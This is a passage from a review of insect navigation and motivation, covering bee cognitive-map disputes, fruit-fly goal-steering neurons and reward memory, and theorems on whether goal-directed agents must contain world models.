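This explanation is ingenious but strained, because it requires the homeward and outward states to be active together, while the rest of the model depends on each shutting the other off. Cruse and Wehner acknowledge that they cannot say why the outward state should be active at all. They also mention a reviewer's simpler suggestion, that these bees had come across a landmark they knew from flights towards the feeder.

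Menzel and his colleagues later anaesthetised bees for six hours, which slowed their internal clocks. Bees use the time of day to read direction from the sun, so this should have made them misjudge direction. The first part of their flight shifted to the east, but they got home as well and as fast as the other bees. The researchers concluded that the bees had used a map of the ground to find the hive.

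Cheung, Collett and colleagues (2014), in *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees*, replied that bees can match views without a compass, so a faulty compass would not disturb the matching. They reconstructed the treeline around the site from satellite maps and two photographs, and blurred it to a resolution of four degrees to approximate a bee's eyesight. At two of the release points, the view that best matched the one from the feeder towards the hive was near the true direction of the hive. They also suggested that the anaesthetic had erased the bees' home vector. The supposedly shifted direction was also the direction of the feeder, and at least 8 of 24 bees in one experiment and 7 of 12 in another flew to the feeder first.

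Menzel objects that the skyline at the site varied by less than two degrees, too little for a bee to see. A low treeline still changes the shade of a coarse pixel in the reconstruction, but it is unknown whether real bees can use such slight differences. Cheung and colleagues are right that the experiment does not rule out view matching, since the original study included no analysis of what the bees could see.

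### What a dance leads a bee to expect

A honeybee that has found food performs a waggle dance in the hive, which conveys the distance and direction of the food but nothing about the landscape on the way. In *Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structures*, Wang, Mach and colleagues (2025) trained a few dancers to fly north along a gravel road to a feeder. They caught bees that had followed the dances and released them at the hive, on a similar road some distance away, or at the edge of level grassland 185 metres from that second road.

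All 21 bees released at the hive first made the kind of straight flight the dance prescribes, as did 19 of 24 released on the other road and 12 of 21 released at the grassland. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant. The two groups differed more clearly in how they searched. Bees released on the road searched along it and along a parallel one, and their search flights were straighter than those of the grassland bees (P = 0.003), which mostly stayed near the release point. Wang and colleagues conclude that the dance had made the bees recall the terrain in the direction it indicated, and so expect a road.

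If so, the bees had linked a vector to remembered scenery, which is the link that Webb's model leaves out. The controls partly support this. Bees from a hive in a different area did not follow the road when released on it, so roads do not seem to attract every bee. But in another control, the dancers had flown over grassland, and bees that had followed their dances still searched partly along the road when released at the same spot, possibly because the feeder lay on that road. The main comparison also used only one road site and one grassland site, so another difference between the sites could explain the result.

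Even if the bees did have an expectation, it need not have come from a map. They had explored the area around the hive and might have learned only that flying north from there means flying along a road.

An earlier experiment is harder to explain in this way. In *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether bees use a dance only as a flying instruction. Menzel, a member of the team, reports that they took bees that had followed a dance and released them at five places away from the hive. The bees flew the course the dance indicated, but they also searched towards the feeder's true location. To do this, a bee would have to know where it was or happen to see views that led it the right way.

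### Several home vectors in one bumblebee

*Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* (Patel, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) tested walking bumblebees with clipped wings in a plain round arena, 1.5 metres across, to avoid uncertainty about what the insects had seen before. Polarised light from above was the only cue to direction. The bees foraged for three days at a feeder in the middle. Before the test, the researchers turned the light by 90 degrees, so that a home vector remembered from training would point at a right angle to the real way home, while a vector from the bee's latest walk would still point correctly.

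At first the bees mostly followed the remembered vector. When it failed, they went back to the feeder and tried the other direction, and over several trips they chose the right direction sooner. The researchers then carried bees directly from the hive to the feeder, so they had no recent walk to rely on. The bees still ran mainly along the line between feeder and hive (P = 0.0018), though they sometimes searched where the old vector led. They must have stored a new home vector without losing the old one.

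Bumblebees appear to have a richer memory than desert ants, which do not seem to recall a stored home vector at a familiar feeder. Patel and colleagues suggest that a bee could build a map by attaching a home vector to each familiar place and combining two of these vectors to travel between places. This would be an intermediate position in the dispute, because the map would consist of separate memories with no overall picture. But the experiment did not test whether bees can combine stored vectors, and it used only one feeder, so the bees never had to match different vectors to different places.

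### A test that would decide between the explanations

Voegeli and colleagues describe an experiment that could show whether an insect has a map or a collection of vectors. The insect first learns to find two feeders, each surrounded by distinctive landmarks. As it sets out for food, the experimenter carries it from the nest to feeder A, which is empty. Because the insect did not walk there, its path integrator still reads (0, 0).

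In the example above, an ant looking for feeder B without a map would walk 20 metres west and 40 metres north, and finish 50 metres from B. An ant with a map would recognise A and walk 50 metres west. To rule out view matching, the experimenter would also have to ensure that the insect had never travelled between the feeders and that none of its stored views would guide it in the right direction. That is difficult with free-flying bees but might be possible in an arena like the one Patel and colleagues used.

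Nobody has yet done this test under well-controlled conditions. Preliminary trials with *Cataglyphis fortis* gave negative results, according to Voegeli and colleagues. If bees passed the test, it would show that they have a model that lets them work out where they are from what they see and choose among several goals from there.

On present evidence, these insects' world models are narrow, though a honeybee's may be considerably broader than an ant's. The desert ant tracks its own position and remembers a few places where it has found food and some views for each direction of travel. It tracks its position accurately as long as it walks. The ants that ran away from their nest had come from a feeder 8 metres away, and they began their search an average of 8.1 metres from the entrance (standard deviation 1.4 metres).

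## Goals, headings and learned values in the fly brain

An ant can switch goals without changing its estimate of where it is, because it stores the goal and the estimate separately and steers by the difference. Researchers have found neurons in the fruit fly's central complex that compare directions in a similar way. They can shift a fly's goal with a laser, which makes the fly turn. Fiore and colleagues compared the central complex to the basal ganglia.

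### A compass, a goal and a turn

In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* (2024), Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues fixed flies in place on a ball floating on air, so that a walking fly turned the ball instead of moving forward. A screen around the fly showed one bright bar, which shifted when the fly tried to turn, much as the sun would shift for a freely turning fly. Flies in this setup often pick a seemingly arbitrary direction relative to the bar and keep to it for hundreds of body lengths.

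The fly's compass is a ring of cells called EPG neurons. At any moment, one patch of the ring is the most active. This patch moves around the ring as the fly turns, so its position gives the fly's heading. FC2 neurons lie side by side across the nearby fan-shaped body. They also have one active patch, but its position gives the direction the fly is trying to go.

When a fly is on course, the two signals point the same way. To separate them, Mussells Pires and colleagues suddenly shifted the bar by 90 degrees and held it there for two seconds, as if the fly had turned. On average, the heading signal shifted by about 90 degrees and the goal signal stayed where it was. The flies then turned back to their old course. These averages come from 14 trials for the heading signal and 17 for the goal signal. They leave out trials in which the fly did not return to its old course, because it might have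 changed its goal.

Recordings alone can't show that FC2 neurons steer a fly, so the researchers used a laser to activate these neurons at one of two sites, about half the width of the fan-shaped body apart. If position in the fan-shaped body represents direction, activating the two sites should send a fly in roughly opposite directions. In 16 flies, the headings for the two sites differed by 166 degrees on average. Ten control flies, whose FC2 neurons did not respond to the laser, did not switch direction this way.

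PFL3 neurons compare the two signals and command a turn. A fly has 24 of them, half for turning left and half for turning right. Mussells Pires and colleagues model the firing rate of one cell as

f( cos(H − H₀) + d cos(G − G₀) )

H is the fly's heading and G is its goal direction. H₀ and G₀ are the heading and goal direction that excite this cell most, d is the weight of the goal input, and f converts the total into a firing rate. The left-turn and right-turn cells receive copies of the heading rotated in opposite directions. When the fly faces its goal, the two groups are equally active. When it veers right, the left-turn cells become more active and the fly turns back.

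Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, independently reached the same conclusion about PFL3 neurons, and also studied a related group called PFL2. Let e be the number of degrees by which the fly faces to the right of its goal. If d is 1 and f simply squares the total, the activity of each group is proportional to

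Left-turn cells: 1 + cos(e − 67.5°)

Right-turn cells: 1 + cos(e + 67.5°)

PFL2 cells: 1 + cos(e − 180°)

The angles are the rotations in Westeinde and colleagues' model, but the squaring is a simplification.

| Fly faces | Left-turn cells | Right-turn cells | PFL2 cells | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its goal | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 | Straight on |
| 90° to the right of its goal | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1 | Turn left |
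| Directly away from its goal | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2 | Fast turn to either side |

With PFL3 neurons alone, a fly facing directly away from its goal would get almost no signal to turn. But flies turned at least as fast after a 180-degree jump as after a 90-degree jump. PFL2 neurons seem to supply the extra speed. When Westeinde and colleagues activated them artificially, walking flies backed up and turned, sometimes left and sometimes right.

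Flies also corrected their course vigorously after some jumps and not at all after others. In Westeinde and colleagues' model, one number scales the input to all these cells, so raising it makes the fly steer harder towards the same goal. If the brain has such a control, it can change how strongly a fly pursues a direction without changing the direction. The cells' voltage changed more during the jumps that flies corrected. But a fly that ignores a jump may have given up its goal, which would be hard to distinguish from steering weakly towards it.

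Some steering doesn't need the compass. Mussells Pires and colleagues blew air at flies from one direction for 30 seconds, and the flies turned into the wind. When the air stopped and the bar jumped by 180 degrees, normal flies turned back to the direction the wind had come from. Some remembered six such directions in one experiment. Flies with silenced compass (EPG) neurons still turned into the wind while it blew, but did not return to its direction afterwards.

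### Following the edge of a smell

Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026), in *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, tested whether flies use this circuit to track food odours. A fly walked on a ball in the dark while a breeze blew from a constant direction. The breeze smelled of cider vinegar whenever the fly was inside an invisible corridor 50 millimetres wide.

The flies in this experiment tracked the odour by following one edge of the corridor. They left the smell after about five seconds on average, wandered in clean air, and came back by a shorter, more direct route. They did the same when the corridor lay at 45 or 90 degrees to the wind, where walking upwind would have taken them away from it. Researchers had mostly described odour tracking differently, as two reflexes that make an insect go upwind when it smells food and zigzag across the wind when it loses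 the smell.

The flies used a remembered direction to get back to the corridor. After a fly had tracked the corridor for ten minutes, the researchers removed it while the fly was outside. The flies kept walking in the direction that had brought them back before, even when this took them hundreds of millimetres from where they had last smelled vinegar. They did not search around that spot, although flies do search nearby when they lose a drop of sugar. In another test, the researchers moved the corridor 20 millimetres further away each time a fly left it, and the flies walked further until they reached it. They seem to store the direction of the corridor's edge but not its distance.

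A fly that keeps walking towards a plume that has vanished looks strongly motivated. But if it has not stored the distance to the plume, it cannot tell when it has gone too far. Such a fly has a weak model even of the plume, though this may suit a drifting smell, because a remembered position would soon be out of date.

Flies can also keep to a remembered direction when it no longer works. Siliciano and colleagues built a corridor from two sections that slanted in opposite directions. Flies that had tracked the first section rarely followed the second, because they kept to the direction that had worked before. The researchers then gave some flies vinegar whenever they happened to walk in the direction the second section required. One session of this training improved their tracking.

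In recordings from six flies, the FC2 signal began to point towards the edge several seconds before the fly turned that way. Silencing either FC2 or EPG neurons made flies worse at returning to the smell.

### A target and an estimate of the present

In the fly's steering circuit, different cells carry the goal direction and the fly's estimate of its own heading. The two signals can also change independently. When the bar jumped, the heading signal changed but the goal signal did not. The laser changed the goal, but the heading signal evidently kept working, since the flies settled on consistent headings.

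However, this falls short of separating values from a world model. Heading is an estimate of the present state, not a prediction of what will happen next. A goal direction is a target and doesn't record how good the outcome in that direction would be, so the same circuit could steer a fly towards food or into a trap.

In the vinegar experiments, the goal direction depended on both evaluation and prediction, because a fly had to find the smell attractive and remember where the edge was. When the corridor's slant changed, the flies presumably liked vinegar as much as before, but they needed a new goal direction to find it. Someone who recorded only from FC2 neurons could not tell whether a new direction came from a change in what the fly wanted or in where it expected to find it.

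The direction a goal signal specifies also depends on the compass. When a fly faces the bar, the position of the active patch in its EPG ring differs from that in other flies, so activating the same FC2 site sent different flies in different directions relative to the bar. Westeinde and colleagues point out that this position can also shift within a single fly as it learns about its surroundings. The fly's stored goals would then have to shift too, or they would point the wrong way. They suggest that whatever process first sets a goal could keep updating it.

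### Innate and learned values

Other circuits determine what is worth approaching. For sweet tastes, a single pair of neurons seems to contribute much of the evaluation. Christie, Dadyala and colleagues (2025), in *From perception to valence*, found that these neurons, named fox, give sweetness its positive value. Their activity could override the natural appeal or unpleasantness of a taste without affecting the flies' ability to tell tastes apart. Recognising a taste is different from predicting it, but an animal must recognise an outcome before it can learn what leads to it.

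Smells take two main routes through an insect's brain. One leads to the lateral horn, which handles innate responses such as attraction to yeast. The other leads to the mushroom body, which stores what the insect has learned about smells. *Remembering Components of Food in Drosophila* (Das, Lin and Waddell, 2016) describes how this learning seems to work. A fruit fly's mushroom body has about 5,000 parallel neurons, and each odour activates a small share of them. Dopamine neurons connect to different zones of the mushroom body, and some are active when the fly gets a reward, others when it gets a punishment. If dopamine arrives in a zone while an odour's neurons are active, it changes their connections to that zone's output. The fly is then more likely to approach or avoid the odour the next time it smells it.

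A fly can hold good and bad memories of one odour at the same time. When hungry flies smelled an odour while eating sugar mixed with something bitter, they at first avoided the odour but later approached it, apparently because the bad memory faded faster than the good one.

In honeybees, stimulating one neuron can replace a sugar reward. *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains* (Giurfa, 2025) describes an experiment in which stimulating this neuron just after an odour taught bees to respond to the odour as they would after training with sugar. Stimulating it just before the odour did not.

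A signal that teaches an insect to approach something need not be attractive in itself. In *Dual roles of Drosophila reward-encoding dopamine neurons*, Lozada-Perdomo, Chen and colleagues (2025) activated all of each fly's reward dopamine neurons at once. The flies avoided this stimulation while it lasted but were later attracted to cues that had accompanied it. The researchers think the dopamine neurons have two effects on the same target cells, activating them immediately and changing their connections for later.

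Innate and learned values come together before they reach the central complex. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence-divergence circuits for multimodal integration of innate and learned opponent valences*, traced the connections in two detailed wiring diagrams of the fly brain. They found a network of about 1,400 neurons on each side, in the superior protocerebrum, that receives signals from both the lateral horn and the mushroom body. Attractive cues, innate or learned, excite these neurons, and aversive cues inhibit them. A single neuron could therefore add up the innate appeal of a food smell and a recent bad experience with it. The network's main output goes to the fan-shaped body, where the goal signal is.

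Wang and colleagues compare the network to a bottleneck that compresses many kinds of sensory information into a few signals of good and bad. If they are right, the signals that reach the fan-shaped body by this route may indicate that something is attractive but not what it is or why. But a wiring diagram can't show how the neurons behave when a fly meets conflicting cues. Recordings give some support for the idea of a combined value. *Dopamine-mediated interactions between short- and long-term memory dynamics*, a study of more than 500 flies, found that some dopamine neurons respond to an odour according to its combined innate and learned value. Their response helps determine whether the fly forms a long-term memory.

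### Hunger and electric shock

Hunger can change which of two conflicting values guides a fly's behaviour. In *A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict* (2026), Bodas, Demirci and colleagues put male flies at one end of a narrow lane with yeasty food at the other. To reach the food, a fly had to cross a grid that delivered a 75-volt shock for one second in every two. About 70 per cent of flies starved for 24 hours crossed within five minutes, but only a few fed flies did. Without food in the lane, starved flies avoided the grid as much as fed ones. These figures exclude flies that never moved from the start or escaped the shocks by walking on the lid.

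Starved flies did not cross without the smell of food, so hunger does not simply dull the effect of the shock. Bodas and colleagues traced the difference to a short chain of neurons. Hunger increases the activity of neurons that release leucokinin, a signalling molecule. Leucokinin strengthens the response to food odour in lateral horn neurons called PV5K1, but has no effect on them without the odour. Active PV5K1 neurons suppress FB2B neurons, a few cells in the fan-shaped body that respond to shock and make the fly avoid it. In starved flies, the FB2B response to shock was normal in clean air but much weaker when the flies could smell food.

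One result does not fit this chain neatly. Silencing FB2B neurons made flies more willing to cross even without food, while activating PV5K1 neurons did so only when food was present. Activating PV5K1 neurons may suppress FB2B neurons less than complete silencing does, or PV5K1 neurons may also make food more attractive by another route. Silencing PV5K1 neurons made starved flies worse at finding food when there was no shock, which favours the second explanation.

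These flies are strongly motivated by the signs given at the start of this report, because they endure a shock for food and do so only when hungry. But they could do this without predicting that food lies beyond the grid. A circuit that weakens avoidance whenever a hungry fly smells food would produce the same behaviour, and the chain that Bodas and colleagues describe could be an innate policy of this kind.

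### Memory for a particular reward

Insects choose between learned cues according to what they need. Das and colleagues report that hungry flies follow odours they have learned to associate with sugar, while thirsty flies follow odours associated with water. Locusts and cockroaches that have learned one cue for protein and another for carbohydrate choose the cue for whichever they lack. If these insects remembered only how good each cue was, they would rank the cues in the same order whatever they needed.

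Satisfying a need can stop an animal from responding to a cue it has learned. *Appetitive and aversive social learning with living and dead conspecifics in crickets* reports that crickets trained to associate an odour with water no longer responded to the odour after they drank their fill. Drinking did not change the odour preferences of untrained crickets, so it had not just made the insects less responsive to smells.

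A more direct test used fly larvae, which have about 10,000 neurons. Larvae stop following a learned odour if they already have as much of the reward as the odour predicts. Schleyer, Miura and colleagues (2015) relied on this in *Learning the specific quality of taste reinforcement in larval Drosophila*. They trained larvae to associate an odour with either fructose, a sugar, or aspartic acid, a component of protein, at equally rewarding concentrations. They then tested the larvae on a plain dish, a dish containing the same reward, and a dish containing the other reward.

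Schleyer and colleagues conclude that larvae remember both how good a reward was and what it was. The larvae stopped searching when the dish held the reward they had been trained with, but when it held the other reward, 68 per cent of the learned response remained. The other reward should have ended the search if larvae remembered only how good the first had been, and should have had no effect if they remembered only which reward it was. The evidence for a general memory of goodness is weaker, because it appeared only when they combined the results for the two rewards.

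Punishments gave an even clearer result. Larvae that had learned to associate an odour with bitter quinine fled from the odour if the dish contained quinine, but not if it contained an equally unpleasant amount of salt. Larvae trained with salt fled from the odour only if the dish contained salt. None of the four substances changed the odour preferences of untrained larvae.

Memories in adult flies can be specific to a particular reward too. *Re-exposure to reward re-evaluates related memories* reports that giving trained flies sucrose again weakened their response to all the odours they had learned to associate with it. Sugars without calories and other foods did not have this effect. A single experience could therefore change the value of several cues at once.

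Flies store more than one value for each cue, but they may not have a world model in which an odour leads to sugar. Separate values for each type of reward, as in Millidge and colleagues' Reward Bases method, would be enough to explain their behaviour. Schleyer and colleagues similarly propose that, in fly larvae, each reward or punishment leaves its own memory in a different zone of the mushroom body. A larva surrounded by fructose could then ignore its fructose memory and still act on its memory of aspartic acid.

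Das and colleagues suggest trying a version of the rats' salt lever experiment on flies, which could use an odour instead of a lever. If a memory of something bad goes to a zone that can only promote avoidance, a fly that became short of salt should still avoid the odour. If it approached the odour at once, as the rats approached the lever, its memory would have to be more flexible.

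## Whether pursuing a goal requires a model of the world

If a fly approached the smell of salt the first time it needed salt, it would be combining a new need with knowledge it already had. Some theorists argue that pursuing any goal successfully requires such knowledge, and that evaluation therefore can never be fully separated from prediction.

They argue that an animal pursuing a goal regulates something, such as its temperature or its distance from the nest, and that whatever regulates a system well must be a model of that system. They conclude that an animal that pursues its goals well must contain a model of its surroundings, so nobody can separate its evaluations from its predictions.

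Even if pursuing a goal requires a model of the world, it doesn't follow that strong motivation requires a good model. Two things can always occur together and still vary independently. A thermostat needs both a thermometer and a set temperature, but changing the set temperature doesn't affect the thermometer. The claim that good regulators must be models also has problems.

### The good regulator theorem

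The claim comes from the title of a paper in cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, concluded that a living brain has to learn by forming models of its environment. In their set-up, a system produces events S at random, a regulator answers each event with a response R, and the two together determine the outcome Z. The regulator succeeds if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising the entropy

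H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is 0 when the outcome is always the same.

Suppose a lizard meets three kinds of weather equally often. In two of them it always ends up warm. In the third it basks or hides with equal probability, and only basking keeps it warm. The lizard is then warm five times out of six, and the entropy of its outcome (warm or not) is about 0.65 bits. If it always basks in the third kind of weather, it is always warm and the entropy falls to 0.

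The proof generalises this. If a regulator gives varying responses to the same event, and these lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always choosing the response with the more common outcome. The best regulators can therefore vary only between responses that have the same outcome, and Conant and Ashby dismiss such variation as "unnecessarily complex". The simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same event:

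R = h(S)

where h is a fixed rule. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its responses are the system's events seen through h.

This is much less than most people mean by a model. As *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) points out, h may give the same response to every event. If the lizard's burrow is warm in all weather, a lizard that never leaves it is a good regulator, although nothing it does depends on the weather. Low entropy is also a strange measure of success, since a thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit would score perfectly. And the proof assumes that the regulator observes the system's state directly, so it doesn't have to infer that state from other evidence.

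Conant and Ashby were mainly interested in regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance before the disturbance takes effect. For instance, a cow in a stream of ice-cold air produces extra heat before its blood cools. Conant and Ashby considered it primitive to wait for an error and then correct it, but Hershberger's account of how a chick approaches food requires only this kind of correction.

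### Repairs to the theorem

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) gives conditions under which a regulator must build a model. The regulator receives information in two stages. It can keep only a summary of the first-stage information, and the second-stage information determines which of many possible tasks it faces. If the regulator performs optimally, stores as little as possible, and might face a wide enough range of tasks, its summary must be equivalent to the probability of each possible state of the system, given the first-stage information.

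A drive could supply the second stage. A rat that may later be hungry, thirsty or short of salt has to remember where to find food, water and salt, including those it doesn't need yet, whereas a rat that could only be hungry would need to remember only the food. This gives a reason for latent learning, and for rats' ability to use what they know about a salt lever as soon as they need salt. But the conditions are demanding, and real animals don't always meet them. In the experiment that van Swieten and Bogacz tried to explain, rats with normal sodium levels seemed to learn little about a cue for salt.

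*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator. It treats the agent and its environment as a single system that moves from one joint state to another. An observer decides which joint states are good, and the agent is a good regulator if some of the good states form a set that the system never leaves once it has entered. When the agent is in internal state x, the observer can interpret it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that accompany x in this set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently as the agent acts and senses, as if it were reasoning from a correct model.

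The theorem is general because an observer attributes the model to the agent, and that model can be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its single "belief", that the door is in one of the acceptable positions, never changes. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one has beliefs that depend on the evidence found so far. Virgo and colleagues expect most animals and robots to fall between these two cases.

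Their theorem also treats beliefs and goals separately. One function assigns to each internal state the environmental states that the agent believes possible, and another assigns the environmental states that would satisfy the agent. Beliefs have to change consistently, but goals only have to include every state the agent believes possible. The observer could therefore attribute a less demanding goal to the same agent without changing its beliefs.

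*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) connects this kind of belief to a stricter notion of model from control theory. But the result requires the controller to observe everything it controls, which no animal can do.

### Competence at many goals

A stronger argument that agents need a model starts from the range of goals they can achieve. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. The probability P(s′ | s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′ never changes. The agent has at least two actions, receives a goal, and chooses its actions without randomness.

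The goals are sequences of steps, such as reaching one state, taking a certain action there, then reaching another state. The number of steps is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. If the agent achieves every goal at least 80 per cent as often as the best possible agent would, for example, its failure rate δ is at most 0.2.

If the agent meets this standard for all goals up to depth n, where n is more than 1, an observer can work out every transition probability from its choices, with an error of at most

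√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose P, the true probability, is 0.8 and δ is 0.2. The upper limit on the error is then 0.2 if the agent can handle goals of depth 11, about 0.06 at depth 101, and 0.02 at depth 1,001. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have accurate information if it succeeds often enough at very long goals. Rare events are an exception, because a small absolute error can be many times larger than the probability itself.

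The observer recovers these probabilities by offering the agent bets. For example, a rat might have a lever that delivers a pellet on 80 per cent of presses. Its goal is to press ten times and get either more than r pellets or at most r, but its first move commits it to one of these outcomes. If r is 7, "more than 7" succeeds 68 per cent of the time, so the rat should choose "more". If r is 8, "more than 8" succeeds only 38 per cent of the time, so it should choose "at most". An observer who sees the rat switch as r rises from 7 to 8 can infer that the lever delivers a pellet on about 80 per cent of presses. A less competent rat might switch one or two numbers too early or too late, making the estimate less precise, but using more presses makes it more precise. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result recovers the whole table of probabilities.

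Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure on agents in a random simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of the agents. The average error still fell as the agents became competent at longer goals, at about the rate the theorem would predict.

The theorem has an important exception for agents whose goals all concern the result of their next action. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to produce that result. It would choose a lever that works 80 per cent of the time over one that works 50 per cent of the time, but it would make the same choice if the figures were 51 and 50. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can work out useful limits on the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal. Much of the behaviour that ethologists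 call innate may work this way, with each stimulus triggering the next movement.

The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the agent plans with that model. An enormous list of responses, one for each goal and situation, would pass the test even if the agent couldn't use the list for anything else. The knowledge in the list would be tacit, much as it is in an innate response.

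### Chance, hidden states and memory

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided they fail less than half the time. These agents still need information about their environment, but an observer can recover it less precisely. The paper also shows that an observer can recover this information using goals with only two alternatives if the agent's choices are not random.

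The extension to agents that cannot see the true state holds even in a world where every state looks the same. In that world, an agent can carry out the test by moving at random, as long as its opening bet is right, and it may achieve its goal without knowing that it has. The result depends on stating goals in terms of the true states. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent in such a world would not need to know anything about how one state leads to another.

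In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) avoids this oddity by asking what an agent must predict about its own future observations. These results require only good average performance. Suppose two histories end with the same sight, but one calls for a confident bet that food will follow and the other for a confident bet that it won't. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two histories must get one of the bets wrong, so a competent agent has to remember the difference. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) also locates the model in memory, for agents that aren't told which task they face.

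Nayebi's results include a role for something like a drive. If the right bet depends on a hidden condition that lasts for some time, a competent agent needs a lasting internal state that tracks the condition. Nayebi compares such states to the bodily signals and emotions that influence many kinds of behaviour at once. But an agent needs to remember only the distinctions that help it do its tasks, so whether it needs a world model depends on those tasks.

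Richens and colleagues point out that if you know two of an agent's goal, world model and policy, you can sometimes work out the third. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model, and other methods derive a goal from a policy and a model. Their own method derives a model from a policy and its goals, so they have to give the same agent one goal after another and see how its choices change. Their theorem therefore assumes that an agent's goal can change while the rest of the agent stays the same. The theorem is good evidence that competence at many goals requires knowledge, but this assumption makes it poor evidence that an agent's goals can't be separated from its world model.

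### What the ant's few goals imply

A desert ant has few places to go, mainly its nest and a handful of feeders. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to think about such limited competence. It proves that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its goal and present state will fall below any fixed standard of performance on some sufficiently long goal. It then examines goals whose success depends on a single transition, such as whether one action in one state leads to a particular result. An agent that does well at these goals must have accurate information about that transition, but may be wrong about everything else. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) similarly infers only a partial model from success at a limited set of intended results.

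Path integration relies only on the fact that a given step changes the ant's position by the same amount anywhere on the salt pan. The ant doesn't need to know what happens when an experimenter picks it up. Wehner's ants never learned the direct way home after being moved, so they showed no skill at that task from which we could infer a model.

The ant's rule for updating its position serves several goals, so it counts as a narrow world model. The theorems can't establish that the ant has this model, because nobody can give an ant a long series of bets. Cifuentes's distinction between true states and observations fits the ant well. The ants that ran away from their nest entrance brought their home vector to about zero, which is the goal as measured by their path integrators, but they missed the real nest.

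### Preferences as expectations

Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, challenges the distinction between evaluation and prediction more directly. It holds that the brain models what causes its sensations and tries to keep the model's predictions and its sensations in agreement. The brain can do this by revising the predictions, which is perception, or by acting to change the sensations. In this theory, preferring to be warm means expecting to be warm and acting to make this true.

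The theory can then measure preferences and forecasts in the same currency, the logarithm of a probability. In its standard models with discrete states, an animal chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, which is

−E[ ln P(o | C) ] − expected information gain

Here o is an outcome, C stands for the animal's preferences, and P(o | C) is the probability of that outcome under those preferences. E is the average over the outcomes the animal predicts if it follows the plan. The last term favours plans from which the animal would learn something about the state it is in.

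Active inference models store preferences separately from predictions, so a researcher can change one without changing the other. A table usually called B contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a list called C contains the preferences. Suppose one door of a maze leads to cheese 90 per cent of the time and water 10 per cent, and the other door does the reverse. The expected information gain is the same for both doors, so it does not affect the choice between them.

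| Preference for cheese and water | Door that usually leads to cheese | Cost of left door | Cost of right door | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | Left | 0.36 | 1.47 | Left |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | Left | 1.47 | 0.36 | Right |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | Right | 1.47 | 0.36 | Right |

The first two rows differ only in C, and the first and last rows differ only in B. Either change makes the animal go right. In these models, evaluation and prediction have the same unit but are separate computations.

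An animal should revise an ordinary forecast when it turns out to be wrong, but a starving animal that revised its expectation of being fed would stop looking for food. Critics of Friston's theory that animals act to avoid surprise have asked why an animal doesn't just stay in a dark, quiet room. Friston and others reply that an animal expects to eat, drink and explore, so staying in the room would surprise it. This is a reasonable reply, but it reintroduces evaluation, as expectations that the animal keeps even when the evidence contradicts them.

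The theory's models of movement are harder to divide into forecasts and commands, because one signal serves as both. The brain predicts how an arm will feel when it reaches its target, and reflexes in the spinal cord move the arm until the prediction comes true.

Richens and colleagues think their theorem supports theories like active inference, which assume that agents have world models. The theorem may support that assumption, but it doesn't show that preferences are a kind of expectation.

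### Signals that describe and direct at once

The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued in the 1990s that the simplest representations describe a situation and direct a response at the same time. She called them "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after a two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A hen's food call means both "food is here" and "come and eat" to her chicks. A honeybee's dance shows other bees where nectar is and directs them to it.

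On Millikan's account, a purely descriptive state is more demanding because the animal must be able to combine it with a separate state that sets a goal before it can affect behaviour. A frog that snaps at a fly may have no way of doing this. One signal could both represent the fly's position and aim the tongue, without a separate belief that a fly is there or a desire to eat it. In that case, an experimenter couldn't remove the desire and leave the belief.

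If a frog stops snapping when it is full, something besides the signal influences its behaviour, but that could be just a switch that blocks the response. For the signal to be a description in its own right, the frog would have to use it for another purpose when it isn't hungry. Honeybees pass this test if they can use a dance to search for the food from an unexpected release point, as Menzel and colleagues report.

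The philosopher Kim Sterelny has described how animals might develop something like beliefs and preferences from such signals. An animal that responds to one cue with one action is easy to mislead, especially if other animals gain by deceiving it. It does better if it can recognise the same thing from several cues. Once the animal uses that information to guide many actions rather than one, the information begins to resemble a belief.

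Preferences need a separate explanation, because an animal driven only by bodily signals could still know a great deal about its surroundings and use that knowledge to respond to the strongest signal. Sterelny suggests that drives become inadequate when an animal has many possible actions and needs things that no bodily signal tracks, such as materials for a tool. The animal then benefits from representing outcomes, ranking them and combining the ranking with its beliefs.

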